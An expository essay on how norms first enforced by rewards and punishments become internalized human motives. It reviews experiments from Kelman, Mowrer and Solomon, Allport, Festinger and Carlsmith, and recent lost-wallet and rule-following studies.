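# How externally rewarded norms become intrinsic human motives

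## What it means to internalize a norm, and how to test for it

People learn many rules from others who praise, pay, blame or punish them. They keep following some of these rules later, when nobody is likely to reward or punish them. Psychologists and sociologists call this change internalization. It matters in practice because laws and customs cover many situations in which no one is watching and a penalty is unlikely. It is hard to observe because someone who has internalized a rule and someone who follows it only out of caution often behave alike.

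A six-year-old boy finds a glove in the playground and gives it to his teacher, who praises him in front of the class. When he keeps a toy car that another child dropped, his parents make him return it and apologize. Twenty years later, he finds a wallet on an empty footpath, with cash and an address inside. He posts it to the owner with the cash still in it and leaves his name off the envelope, so he can expect neither thanks nor blame.

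At least five things could explain the later act, and the owner can't tell which from the returned money alone. He may fear that someone will find out after all, perhaps through a camera he overlooked. He may act from habit. He may know that he would feel guilty if he kept the money. He may believe that people ought to give back what is not theirs. Or he may like puzzles and enjoy tracing a stranger.

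### The terms

A norm is a shared rule about what one should or should not do, backed at first by other people's approval or disapproval. Social scientists don't agree on a single definition, but the reference article *Norms* identifies three elements that many definitions share: a norm prescribes or forbids some behavior, people other than the actor enforce it, and members of a group recognize it and feel entitled to enforce it. They enforce it through sanctions, which are rewards for keeping the norm or punishments for breaking it, such as a teacher's praise or a fine.

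Internalization is the process by which a person comes to follow a norm for reasons that no longer depend on outside sanctions. In the 1950s, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished it from compliance, which is following a norm because of an expected reward or punishment. As Kelman (2006) restates the distinction in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, a person who complies wants a favorable reaction from someone else, while a person who has internalized a position holds it because it fits his own values. The sociologist John Finley Scott, quoted in *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, pointed out that the word "internalization" is a metaphor for something moving from outside the mind to inside it, but the metaphor leaves open what moves.

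Of the five explanations, fear of being found out is compliance, and belief in the rule is internalization. Guilt is harder to classify. For the sociologist Talcott Parsons, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarizes, guilt or shame at the thought of breaking a norm is a typical sign that a person has internalized it. Later psychologists, who distinguish finer degrees of internalization, count guilt as a partial form. Whether habit counts is disputed. *How we learn social norms* proposes that a person could take on a new norm as one of his values, as a record of what the majority does, or as a stored default that he falls back on when he is unsure. The last is close to habit, and it is not obvious that a habit is a reason at all. Someone who returns wallets only because he always has needs no sanctions, but it would be odd to say that he values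 honesty.

### Endorsing an act without enjoying it

Enjoyment is a separate matter, and the vocabulary for it causes confusion. *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) calls people intrinsically motivated when they do something out of interest or enjoyment and need no further result from it. Anything done for a result separate from the activity itself is extrinsically motivated, including things done to avoid guilt.

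They illustrate the point with three imaginary schoolgirls on the weekend before a biology exam. One wants to be a veterinarian and studies willingly because the material matters for that career. Another sits resentfully over the open book because her parents insist, and takes in little. A third works very hard and says she felt she had no choice but to live up to her family's standards. None of them is intrinsically motivated, which would mean studying because she found the biology itself interesting. The future veterinarian studies for the sake of something else she cares about, and she endorses the work without necessarily liking it.

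The same holds for returning the wallet. A man can find it a nuisance to walk to the post office in the rain and still be quite sure that he ought to go. Deci and colleagues would call his motive extrinsic, however deeply he holds it, because he acts so that the owner will get the money back.

Philosophers and economists often use "intrinsic" in another sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) calls a motive to follow a norm intrinsic if the person follows the norm for its own sake, whatever sanctions he expects. This is close to what psychologists mean by "internalized", and it doesn't depend on whether he enjoys following the norm. When a study reports "intrinsic" motivation, readers therefore need to check whether the researchers measured enjoyment or following the norm for its own sake.

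### Five tests

Following a norm looks the same whatever the motive, so researchers change the circumstances and see whether the behavior continues. They can remove the sanction or the observer, make the norm more burdensome to follow, or change the situation. They can also ask people about their motives.

The most direct test is to remove the sanction. If people follow a norm only for a reward, they should stop when the reward is gone. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tried this with a deliberately pointless rule. Participants, most of them American online workers, moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money, worth one dollar, and lost one unit per second. The instructions said that they would earn most by moving as fast as possible, but also that the rule was to wait for green. Waiting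 cost them half their money or a little more. Jumping the light carried no punishment and harmed no one.

Even so, 70% waited. Among participants who first answered questions about what waiting would cost them, 58% waited. When the researchers later made a violation cancel a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, conformity rose from 55% to 61%. A 10% chance of losing all one's earnings for a violation added almost nothing to that, and a 90% chance raised conformity to 78%, so most of the rule-following occurred without any sanction.

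People who pass this test aren't simply calculating reward and penalty, but they may be acting out of habit. Most adults have stopped at red lights thousands of times. Fewer people waited when they had just worked out how much waiting would cost them, which suggests that some of the others waited without thinking. Gächter and colleagues also ran a version with no traffic light, only a grey area and a cross that disappeared, and 60% still waited. A habit of stopping at traffic lights can't explain that result, but a broader habit of following instructions could.

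The next step is to test whether the change lasts without an audience. In an experiment Kelman published in 1958, Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. Each interview presented the speaker as powerful (in control of things the students needed), attractive, credible, or none of these. The students then gave their opinions three times: once when the speaker could see their answers, once when he couldn't but was still on their minds, and once when neither was true. Those who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change of opinion only when he could see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed it as long as he was on their minds. Those who had heard the credible speaker showed it in all three conditions, as Kelman's account of internalization predicts.

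Someone who keeps following a rule after an observer leaves is not performing for that observer, but may still be performing for an imagined one. The participants at the traffic light were alone and anonymous, yet about 90% of people whom Gächter and colleagues asked to judge the task thought that others would find jumping the light inappropriate. The researchers then had further participants decide whether to wait given each of several levels of disapproval and, separately, given each of several levels of obedience by others. Only about 23% followed the rule at every level. Many of the rest waited only if enough other people disapproved of jumping the light, or if enough others waited.

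The 23% seems the better estimate of how many people had a reason that didn't depend on others, and the paper treats it as a lower bound. On Parsons's theory, what others do should make no difference to someone who has internalized a norm. But a person might have internalized a conditional norm, such as "wait if people generally wait", and would then fail this version of the test without being a mere conformist.

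One test is to increase what a person must give up to follow the norm. A mild liking for the act, or a weak habit, should give way as the sacrifice grows. The best-known evidence comes from *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), in which assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, post offices, museums and police stations in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case with business cards, a shopping list and a key, and some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time when there was no money and 51% when there was. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried $94.15, and the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15.

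Of 299 people asked to predict the American results, 64% thought that reporting would fall as the money increased, and 18% correctly thought that it would rise. Among 279 leading academic economists, 49% predicted a fall and 29% a rise.

Fear of detection does not seem to explain the pattern, since bystanders, security cameras, and differences in state law on lost property did not account for it. People surveyed also did not expect a larger reward for returning more cash. Cohn and colleagues point to two other motives. Wallets with a key, which is valuable only to the owner, were returned 9 percentage points more often than wallets without one, so some finders cared about the owner's loss. Survey respondents also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but the key did not reliably change that feeling.

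This isn't a clean test of cost, because extra money makes keeping the wallet both more tempting and a worse thing to do. Extra money may also make finders less suspicious, which could explain some of the extra returns. In an online experiment with 1,052 Chinese participants, reported in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to take account of local norms* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), people suspected a scam more when the wallet was empty than when it held a large sum. The people in the field experiment were also employees at work, facing a stranger who had just handed them the wallet, which differs from finding one on an empty footpath.

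Someone who fails the test may still have internalized the norm. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* gives the example of a diner who feels the pull of the norm to leave a 20% tip but keeps the money. He is motivated to tip, but another motive is stronger.

Changing the situation tests whether conduct carries over to places unlike the one where the person learned it. If it does, that counts most strongly against habit as the explanation, because habits depend on familiar cues. In another of Kelman's experiments, from 1960, participants heard a recorded case for a new program of science education. One version added that groups the participants admired supported the program, and another showed how it would serve the value of personal responsibility. The second version produced attitudes that people extended more readily to other issues. Conduct that comes from a broad enough habit, or from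 a general wish to please, could still pass this test.

A failure in a new setting may only mean that the researchers measured the wrong thing. Cohn and colleagues recorded their lowest reporting rate in China, 7% for wallets without money, but they counted only emails to the owner, and ordinary Chinese citizens seldom use email. When Hung and colleagues put a code on the wallet that opened a page in the messaging app WeChat, the average reporting rate was 59.3%, although they warn against comparing the two figures directly because the designs differed. *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, lists one repeat of the original study, by Yang and colleagues in 2023, also in China. Yang's team received about as few emails as Cohn's team but recovered many more of the wallets, so some finders had evidently kept them safe without writing to anyone.

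None of these four tests separates guilt from conviction very well, because either can keep people following a norm when they are alone or when it requires a large sacrifice. To tell the two apart, one has to ask people why they follow the norm. The third schoolgirl studied very hard, and only her answer showed her motive. Deci and colleagues describe a questionnaire that asks children to rate possible reasons for doing their schoolwork, including avoiding trouble, not wanting to feel bad about themselves, thinking it important to understand the subject, and having fun.

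Asking people whether they have internalized a norm is unreliable because they may overstate or understate their commitment to it. People profess norms they do not follow, and they can also act more tolerantly than prevailing attitudes suggest. In 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported being treated tolerantly in America despite widespread anti-Chinese attitudes. People also hide good motives. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms cites evidence that those who return a lost wallet or give to beggars often give a selfish reason, apparently because they think others expect self-interest.

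### Why the conduct does not simply fade

The man on the footpath is puzzling because behavior learned for a reward normally weakens once the reward stops, which psychologists call extinction. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses less and less after the food runs out. If praise taught the man to hand in lost property as a boy, and nobody has praised him for it in twenty years, we would expect him to have stopped.

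One reply from learning theory is that extinction does not erase what the animal learned. According to *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021), extinction depends mainly on new learning that suppresses the old response, chiefly in the setting where the new learning happened. The old response can therefore return in a different setting. This explains why a response comes back after it has stopped, but it doesn't explain the man's honesty, which may never have lapsed.

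Another reply is the partial reinforcement effect, in which behavior that was rewarded only some of the time usually lasts longer without rewards than behavior that was rewarded every time. The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* outlines an account by Mowrer and Jones, in which the animal has to learn to tell the new situation, without rewards, from the old one, and this is harder if the rewards were irregular. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, see such persistence as an evolved strategy for surviving where food is unpredictable. Parents and teachers certainly praise irregularly, so this effect must account for some of what people keep doing. It fits less well where the person knows that no reward is coming. Gächter and colleagues had one group do the traffic-light task three times alone, losing money each time they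 waited. Among those who had answered the questions about cost, 50% waited in the first round, 63% in the second and 59% in the third. Waiting showed no sign of fading, though three rounds are not many.

*Extinction of an Operant* (Dewey, 2007) gives the usual textbook exception to extinction, which is that a behavior will continue without outside rewards if it is rewarding in itself. This explains why people keep playing games and doing puzzles, but it does not obviously explain why someone waits at a pointless light or walks to the post office in the rain. Either he still feels some internal reward or penalty, such as guilt, or he now has a reason for acting that depends on neither.

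## Conscience as learned fear and adopted authority, up to the 1960s

Most early theories of conscience held that punishment continues even when the parents are no longer watching. When a man thinks of keeping a wallet he found, something in him still punishes him, so there is no reason to expect extinction of his honesty. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, thought this punishment came from a part of the mind modeled on the parents. American learning theorists took Freud seriously but wanted something they could test in a laboratory. They thought the punishment came from fear, and that a rat or a dog could acquire the same kind of fear.

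### The superego

Freud set out his theory of conscience in *The Ego and the Id* (1923) and *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930). He thought small children have no conscience. A small child leaves forbidden things alone because he depends on his parents and fears losing their love, and he will take what is forbidden if he is sure nobody will find out. At around five, he deals with his jealousy and fear of his parents by identifying with them, which means he tries to become like them and takes over their authority. From then on he has an inner judge, which Freud called the superego. Freud held that guilt is what a person feels when the superego condemns him.

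The theory explains two facts about guilt that fear of being caught does not. A person can feel guilty about an act no one else knows of, because he can't hide it from himself. He can also feel guilty about something he only wished to do.

Freud also noticed that gentle parents can raise children with very harsh consciences. He thought this happened because the child dares not express his anger at his parents, so it goes into the superego and turns against him. That may be true, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any upbringing, because a harsh conscience can be explained as copied from strict parents or, if the parents were gentle, as the child's own anger turned inward.

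Later researchers kept the idea of identification and treated it as ordinary learning. *Children and Compliance*, a comparison of studies of how children are socialized, describes two versions. Robert Sears held that a child imitates the people he identifies with, and that each identification prepares him for a more complex one. John Whiting suggested in 1961 that guilt comes from identifying with the male role, which he considered more punitive and unforgiving than the female one. These accounts explain whose standards a child adopts, but not why those standards still influence him when the people he learned them from are absent.

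### How fear could replace the parent

The learning theorist Clark Hull relied on secondary reinforcement, in which something that regularly accompanies a reward becomes rewarding too. A parent's smile comes with food and warmth, so a child will work for the smile. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a recent philosophical paper, extends the idea. In its account, babies learn that a caregiver's mood predicts what will happen to them, so they begin to judge events by the caregiver's reaction, and eventually they value approval for its own sake as well as for what it brings. The paper offers this only as a possible history of how approval got its power.

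This would explain why a boy cares about his teacher's praise, but not why a man returns a wallet anonymously, since no one praises him for it. He could praise himself, but secondary rewards also wear off when no other reward follows them. Self-praise should therefore wear off too, which leaves his honesty unexplained.

Fear looked more promising. In 1948, Neal Miller gave rats shocks in a white compartment from which they could run into a black one. He then turned off the shock and closed the door between the two. Many of the rats still learned to turn a small wheel that opened the door. Escaping the white compartment had become a reward in itself, so an animal could learn something new out of fear, without further shocks.

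The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer used conditioned anxiety to explain restraint. Suppose a boy reaches for another child's toy car and his mother shouts at him. The shout frightens him. After a few repetitions, the sight of the car, the thought of having it and the feel of his arm going out frighten him too, because they came just before the shout. The next time he starts to reach, he is afraid before anyone speaks. He pulls his hand back, the sensations of reaching stop, and the fear subsides. That relief rewards him for pulling back, much as food rewards a rat for pressing a lever. He gets this reward each time he restrains himself, even when he is alone.

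Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, quotes Mowrer's argument that this is the same learning that makes an animal flee when a signal warns of shock. The animal's warning comes from outside, such as from a buzzer, while the boy's comes from his own movements and intentions, so it goes wherever he does.

### Tests on dogs and schoolboys

If Mowrer was right, restraint could last long after punishment stopped. The best-known evidence came from an experiment by Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne (1953), who put dogs in a box with two compartments separated by a barrier. A signal came on, and 10 seconds later the floor gave a strong shock unless the dog had jumped to the other side. Once the dogs were jumping in time, the researchers disconnected the shock but kept giving the signal, 10 times a day for 20 days. The dogs kept jumping through the 200 trials and tended to jump faster over time.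 Most kept jumping even when the researchers electrified the side they were jumping to.

A dog that jumps in time never stays long enough to find out that the shock is off, and each jump brings relief. This is an answer to the extinction puzzle of why the dog keeps jumping after the shocks have stopped.

Relief seems to strengthen deliberate acts much better than reflexes, which is encouraging for a theory of conscience. Solomon compared dogs that had to respond to a warning by crossing a box with dogs that had to respond by lifting a paw. Many of the first group had learned after 5 to 15 trials. The second group, 30 dogs in an experiment by Brogden, needed roughly 200 to 600, and responses that were hard to learn also extinguished sooner. Solomon attributed the difference to reflex, because a shock makes a dog jerk its paw up involuntarily.

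Psychologists disagreed about whether punishment had lasting effects. B. F. Skinner had found that rats slapped on the paw pressed a lever less for a while, but made as many presses in total before stopping as rats that had not been slapped. He concluded that punishment only suppresses behavior for a time. Solomon called this a legend. He pointed out that a shock of about 0.1 milliampere may only alert an animal, while 4 milliamperes can stop the behavior for good, with temporary and partial effects in between. He also thought it mattered whether the animal had another way to get what it wanted. Whiting and Mowrer had rewarded rats for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it, and then opened a second route. The rats never went back to the first.

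Solomon saw a connection with human morality. Vassar Chronology's *February 28, 1962* (1962) lists his public lecture "Conscience and Resistance to Temptation in Dogs and Children". In *Punishment* he described how his laboratory swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. The puppies ate the pellets eagerly, but when offered only horsemeat, they starved to death.

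In 1968, Solomon, Lucille Turner and Michael Lessac published a fuller experiment on puppies. It tested the fear account's prediction that fear should attach most strongly to whatever comes just before the punishment. A swat at the first touch of the meat should therefore make a puppy afraid to start eating, while a later swat should make it afraid of having eaten. The experimenters hit some puppies as soon as they touched the horsemeat, others after 5 seconds and others after 15 seconds. All three groups learned to leave the meat alone while the experimenter sat there. The experimenter then left hungry puppies alone with plenty of meat and only a few pellets. The puppies that had been swatted immediately held out for days, while those swatted after 15 seconds gave in within minutes. The late group looked frightened mostly after eating.

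Justin Aronfreed and Arthur Reber (1965) had already tested the same idea on schoolboys. Each boy chose several times between an attractive toy and a dull one. An adult said no to some boys as they reached for the attractive toy, and to others only after they had picked it up. When the adult later left each boy alone with another attractive toy, most of those who had been stopped early left it alone, while most of the others touched it. The result fits the theory, but there is a simpler explanation. A boy who heard "no" as he reached knew exactly what the adult forbade, whereas one who was allowed to pick the toy up first may have been less sure. The test also came only minutes after the scolding, so it is weak evidence about how a rule survives for twenty years.

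Delay itself reliably weakens punishment. In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior* (2024), rats seeking sweet food tolerated stronger shocks when the shocks were delayed. The rats that were hardest to deter had developed less conditioned fear, as Mowrer would have expected. They did not want the food more or feel less pain than the others.

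A puppy that cowers after stealing meat may be expecting punishment rather than feeling guilty. Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?* raises the possibility that a mess on the carpet has come to signal a scolding. Owners also tend to scold a dog less if it looks guilty, so the look may help the dog avoid punishment. If so, the behavior is closer to compliance than to conscience.

Experiments with pigeons raised more problems for the theory. In 1972, Mahoney and Bandura trained two pigeons to peck a lighted disk before eating from an open tray of grain, by dropping the tray out of reach whenever a bird ate first. After this punishment stopped, both birds went on pecking first for hundreds of trials, which looked a little like self-control. Caplan (1974), in *Determinants of "Pre-Moral" Development in Pigeons*, repeated the procedure with 30 birds in ten groups and varied how likely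 punishment remained. Birds that still faced a 75% chance of losing the grain kept to the rule better than birds facing 50%, 25% or none, but only for about the first 500 trials, after which the groups were indistinguishable. Stricter training and having had no earlier period of free food both made the habit last longer. Caplan concluded that the birds were likely to peck first only when eating first brought punishment. Each group had only three birds, so the comparisons are rough.

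The pigeons may have differed from Solomon's dogs partly because losing some grain is much milder than a strong shock. But a pigeon that eats first even once, and gets its grain, also learns that the rule no longer applies. People are more like the pigeons, since most adults have kept a borrowed pen or ridden a bus without paying, and nothing happened. If fear alone kept them honest, each of these lapses should have weakened it.

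### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), Gordon Allport, a personality psychologist at Harvard, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. What began as a means becomes an end, so he thought it was a mistake to look for the old penalty or reward inside the adult. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea after becoming a rich banker. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up devoted to the subject. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when nobody would notice and careful work loses him money.

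The workman closely resembles the man with the wallet. In Allport's account, the workman cares about good work now, and how he came to care is only history. Allport would not say that the workman fears an inner parent or feels relief each time he planes a board properly. Allport extended this to morality, arguing that a child begins life completely selfish and would stay that way unless his motives really changed.

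He also had laboratory evidence. W. C. Olson had irritated rats' ears by applying collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, twice, four days apart. A month after the first application, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats still cleaned them far more than untreated rats did. Other rats kept taking a long path to food for a time after learning a short one. These are good examples of behavior outlasting its cause, but Olson did not report whether the ear cleaning was permanent, and it would be strange to say that the rats had come to value clean ears.

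The main objection is that "functional autonomy" names the change without explaining it. Allport applied the term to scratching rats, phobias, smoking, interrupted tasks, a mother's love and Pasteur's devotion to research. These all persist, but probably not from a single cause. The principle also doesn't predict which means will become ends. Many students, for example, take a course because the hour suits them and have no further interest in the subject.

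Allport did offer part of a mechanism, in reply to the British psychologist William McDougall. McDougall had asked why, if skills can turn into motives, people don't feel an ever stronger urge to walk or get dressed. Allport answered that only unfinished things drive us. A learner is eager to drive until he can do it without thinking, but a scientist or a craftsman never finishes, so his interest lasts. This is a reasonable account of vocations, but it suits norms less well, because returning a wallet leaves nothing unfinished. Few people who return one seem to be working on becoming honest, even if that task is never complete.

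### Kelman's three processes

By the 1950s, social psychologists were asking more narrowly when going along with others changes what a person thinks. In his doctoral research, Kelman gave seventh-graders a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then had them write essays. He pressed one group hard to support the message, promising them an attractive reward, and left another group much freer. The first group wrote the most obedient essays, but the second changed their opinions more, and this held even for those who had argued against the message.

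So people could conform outwardly without privately accepting a norm. Kelman then added a third process, identification, between compliance and internalization, because religious converts and victims of "brainwashing" really do change their beliefs, yet the new beliefs depend heavily on the group that supports them. Someone identifies with a person or group when he accepts their influence to maintain a relationship that is part of how he sees himself. He may want to be like the other person, as Freud's child does, or he may want to play his own part properly, as a patient does with a doctor.

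| Process | Why the person goes along | When the behavior appears | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance | To gain a reward or approval, or avoid punishment or disapproval | When the other person can observe it | He finds that rewards now depend on something else |
| Identification | To maintain a relationship that helps define him | When he has the relationship in mind | The behavior no longer serves a satisfying relationship |
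| Internalization | The behavior fits his own values | When those values bear on the matter | He decides that something else serves his values better |

Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, tested the scheme with the recorded interviews on school segregation. The powerful speaker produced compliance, the attractive speaker produced identification, and the credible speaker produced internalization. The scheme has lasted well. Wood (2000), in *Attitude change*, found that researchers who had spent forty years distinguishing two motives, wanting to be right and wanting to meet expectations, were converging on three. Wood cited Kelman's paper as an early example of the three-motive view.

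The experiment supports only limited conclusions. Students heard one recording and filled in questionnaires, whereas a child gets years of praise and scolding, and nobody tempted the students to do anything. More importantly, on Kelman's account a person internalizes a new position because it fits values he already holds. This explains how an adult with values acquires another opinion, but not how a child acquires his first values, which Freud and Mowrer had tried to explain.

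### New situations, and rules people agree with

A conditioned fear is tied to the sights and movements that came before the punishment, and how far it spreads beyond them is not obvious. Miller and his colleagues trained rats to run down an alley for food, then shocked them until they stopped running. The rats ran again in a similar alley, so their eagerness for food had carried over better than their fear. Solomon thought this comparison was unfair because the rats had practiced the whole run toward the food but never an equally long retreat. He guessed that in a fairer experiment, fear and eagerness would carry over equally well. Even then, the fear would carry over only to the extent that the new alley resembled the old one.

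Dollard and Miller argued that words can connect a learned fear to acts that look nothing like the one originally punished. Suppose a mother shouted at her son for taking a toy car, and as an adult he considers hiding income on his tax return. If he has learned to call both acts "stealing", his fear can spread from the first to the second. That is plausible, but he first has to judge that hiding income is a kind of stealing, and the pairing of acts with punishments doesn't explain how he does so.

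Fear is also different from agreement. Someone whose parents forbade card games on Sunday may feel conditioned anxiety at a Sunday card table decades after he stopped seeing anything wrong with it. Other people pay their taxes in full because they think they should, and feel no dread at the thought of cheating. A person who agrees with a rule can usually see when it no longer applies. A starving man who respects other people's property can still decide that his life matters more than the owner's meat. Solomon's puppies had no reason for the rule that they could weigh against their hunger, and they starved beside food that nobody else needed.

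## Whether mild pressure changes values more than strong pressure, 1957 to now

In 1957, the social psychologist Leon Festinger published a theory implying that a child who obeys a mild warning is more likely to come to agree with it than a child who obeys a frightening one. It also implied that a small payment can change a person's mind, while a large one only gets him to cooperate. By contrast, if people behave well because they have learned to fear punishment, harsher punishment should make them behave better, as Solomon thought stronger shocks did with animals.

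### Why weak pressure might work better

Festinger's theory concerns cognitions, bits of knowledge or opinion, including knowledge of one's own actions. Two related cognitions are dissonant when one implies the opposite of the other. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues give the example of Paul, who denounces cruelty to animals at dinner while eating a steak. Festinger held that people find such a conflict unpleasant and try to get rid of it. Paul could give up steak, but he may find it easier to decide that animals on good farms don't suffer.

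Someone who has acted against his own opinion can't undo the act, but he can change the opinion. How much he needs to change it depends on what other reasons he had for acting as he did. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) treats total dissonance as a function of D / (D + C), where D is the sum of everything that conflicts with the act and C is the sum of everything that supports it.

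According to the hypothesis psychologists call insufficient justification, people who comply under slight pressure change their attitude to account for what they did. Suppose a boy leaves a toy alone although he wants it. To use invented numbers, if wanting the toy counts for 4 and a threat just strong enough to stop him counts for 5, the dissonance ratio is 4/(4 + 5), or about 0.44. If the threat counts for 16, the ratio is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2. A threat that is too weak doesn't stop him, so dissonance is greatest when the threat is only just strong enough. A stronger threat gives him more reason for having left the toy alone, and so less need to change his mind about it.

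In Kelman's comic book experiment, the children under less pressure changed their opinions more. This fits the prediction, although Kelman had expected a larger reward to produce more change. Festinger and Carlsmith considered the result inconclusive because more children had complied when the reward was larger, so those who complied for a small reward may already have differed from those who complied for a large one.

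### One dollar or twenty

For their own experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith recruited 71 male students at Stanford University, who came one at a time for what they thought was a study of performance. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of 12 spools with one hand. He spent another half hour turning 48 square pegs, a quarter turn at a time.

The experimenter then told the student that the study compared people who came in with no expectations and people who had heard beforehand that the tasks were fun. With some embarrassment, he said that the assistant who usually told them this had cancelled. He asked the student to fill in by talking to the young woman waiting next door, and to be on call in future. He offered some students one dollar for this and others twenty, which was a lot of money in 1959. He did not ask a control group to do this.

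The woman worked for the researchers. When a student praised the tasks, she said a friend had found them boring, and most students assured her they were very interesting. Afterwards an interviewer who didn't know how much, if anything, each student had been paid asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, for what seemed to be an unrelated survey. On a scale from −5 to +5, the control group averaged −0.45, the students who got twenty dollars −0.05, and the students who got one dollar +1.35. If the size of the payment made no difference, a gap that large between the two paid groups would turn up about three times in a hundred. The one-dollar group was also the most willing to take part in a similar experiment, but chance could more easily explain that difference.

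One rival explanation was that the students paid one dollar had argued harder and talked themselves into it. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters scored them without knowing how much each student was paid. If anything, the students paid twenty dollars had been slightly more persuasive.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers left 11 students out of the analysis, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the other. Two of the seven had told the woman that the tasks were boring and that they had been hired to say otherwise. Another demanded her phone number so he could explain later. These were probably among the students whose opinions had changed least, so leaving them out may have raised the one-dollar group's average.

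Even if the result is sound, a student who decides that turning pegs was mildly interesting has not acquired a value. Researchers could learn about norms only by giving people a rule to follow.

### The forbidden toy

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested the idea on 22 children of about four at the Harvard Preschool. The experimenter had spent several weeks playing at the school, so the children knew him well. He showed each child five toys, including a battery-powered tank and a steam shovel, and ranked them by asking which toy the child would rather play with in each of the ten possible pairs. He then put the second-ranked toy on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for 10 minutes.

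In the mild version, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child played with the toy. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, and half of them had the mild one first. The experimenter watched through a one-way mirror. One or two children touched the toy, but none played with it under either threat. The researchers were therefore comparing the same children throughout, which removes the problem with Kelman's experiment.

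When the experimenter came back, he let the child play briefly with all the toys, including the forbidden one, and then went through the pairs again. Aronson and Carlsmith counted how many children ranked the forbidden toy higher or lower than before.

| Condition | Ranked it higher | No change | Ranked it lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
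| No threat, toy taken away | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| About 45 days after mild threat | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| About 45 days after severe threat | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The difference between the two threats was larger than chance would easily produce, but much of it came from the 14 children who liked the toy more after the severe threat. To check whether the threat's severity had made the toy more attractive, the researchers brought back half the children several weeks later, and the experimenter took the second-ranked toy away with him without making a threat. Seven of these 11 children ranked it higher afterwards. So a toy became more attractive when children couldn't play with it, even without a threat, perhaps because they had grown tired of the others. The mild threat counteracted this increase, and the severe threat had no visible effect on it.

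The effect was less certain 45 days later. Five of the 11 children who had started with the mild threat still ranked the toy lower, compared with two of the 11 who had started with the severe one. The difference was in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance. Aronson and Carlsmith weren't surprised, since a single mild threat is a tiny part of a child's life. They thought a lasting change would take consistently mild threats over a long period.

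The experiment has other limits. The man who made the threats also asked for the rankings, so he knew which ranking the theory predicted from each child. The severe threat included an insult and the loss of a friend, so it differed in kind from the mild threat of annoyance. After the mild threat, more than half of the children did not lower their ranking of the toy.

The change in the others was in their liking for a toy. A boy who decides that the steam shovel is dull is no longer tempted by it, but he has not concluded that playing with forbidden toys is wrong. Aronson and Carlsmith hoped the effect would extend to values. They suggested that a parent who responds mildly to a child's aggression might teach him to think less of aggression, and noted that harshly punished children tend to be more aggressive. But aggressive children may also provoke harsher punishment.

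### Weeks later, and in another game

A stronger test is whether children still avoid the toy once the ban is gone. Jonathan Freedman ran this test in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). An adult told children not to play with a very desirable toy, under a strong or a mild threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, with the threat withdrawn, the children who had obeyed got another chance to play with it. Those who had obeyed the mild threat were less likely to play with it than those who had obeyed the strong one. Popular retellings give different figures for how many children played, but the same direction of difference.

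Freedman's experiment comes much closer to the tests for internalization than a ranking of toys does, because he removed the threat, let weeks pass and watched what the children did. But the comparison assumes that the mild and severe threats had held back similar children the first time. Freedman also used the same toy both times, so a child might have left it alone later because he had stopped wanting it.

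In 1973, the psychologist Mark Lepper reported an experiment in which second-graders first resisted a forbidden toy under a mild or a severe threat. About three weeks later, a different adult had them play an unrelated game, in which they could win prizes by falsifying their scores. The children who had obeyed the mild threat cheated less than those who had obeyed the severe one.

Lepper's result is more relevant to norms than the others, and it is harder for Festinger's theory to explain. Deciding that a toy is dull gives a child no reason to be honest about his score. The mild threat must have changed more in these children than their opinion of the toy.

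### Learning about oneself by watching

Another psychologist, Daryl Bem, had already proposed a theory that could explain such a change, called self-perception theory. He argued in the 1960s that people often don't know their own attitudes very well, and work them out much as an onlooker would, from what they do and under what circumstances. An onlooker learns little about what a man thinks of a dull task if he is paid twenty dollars to praise it, but may suppose he means it if he is paid only one. Bem thought the man draws the same conclusion about himself. When Bem described Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment to other people and asked them to guess the students' opinions, they guessed that students paid one dollar had enjoyed the tasks more than those paid twenty.

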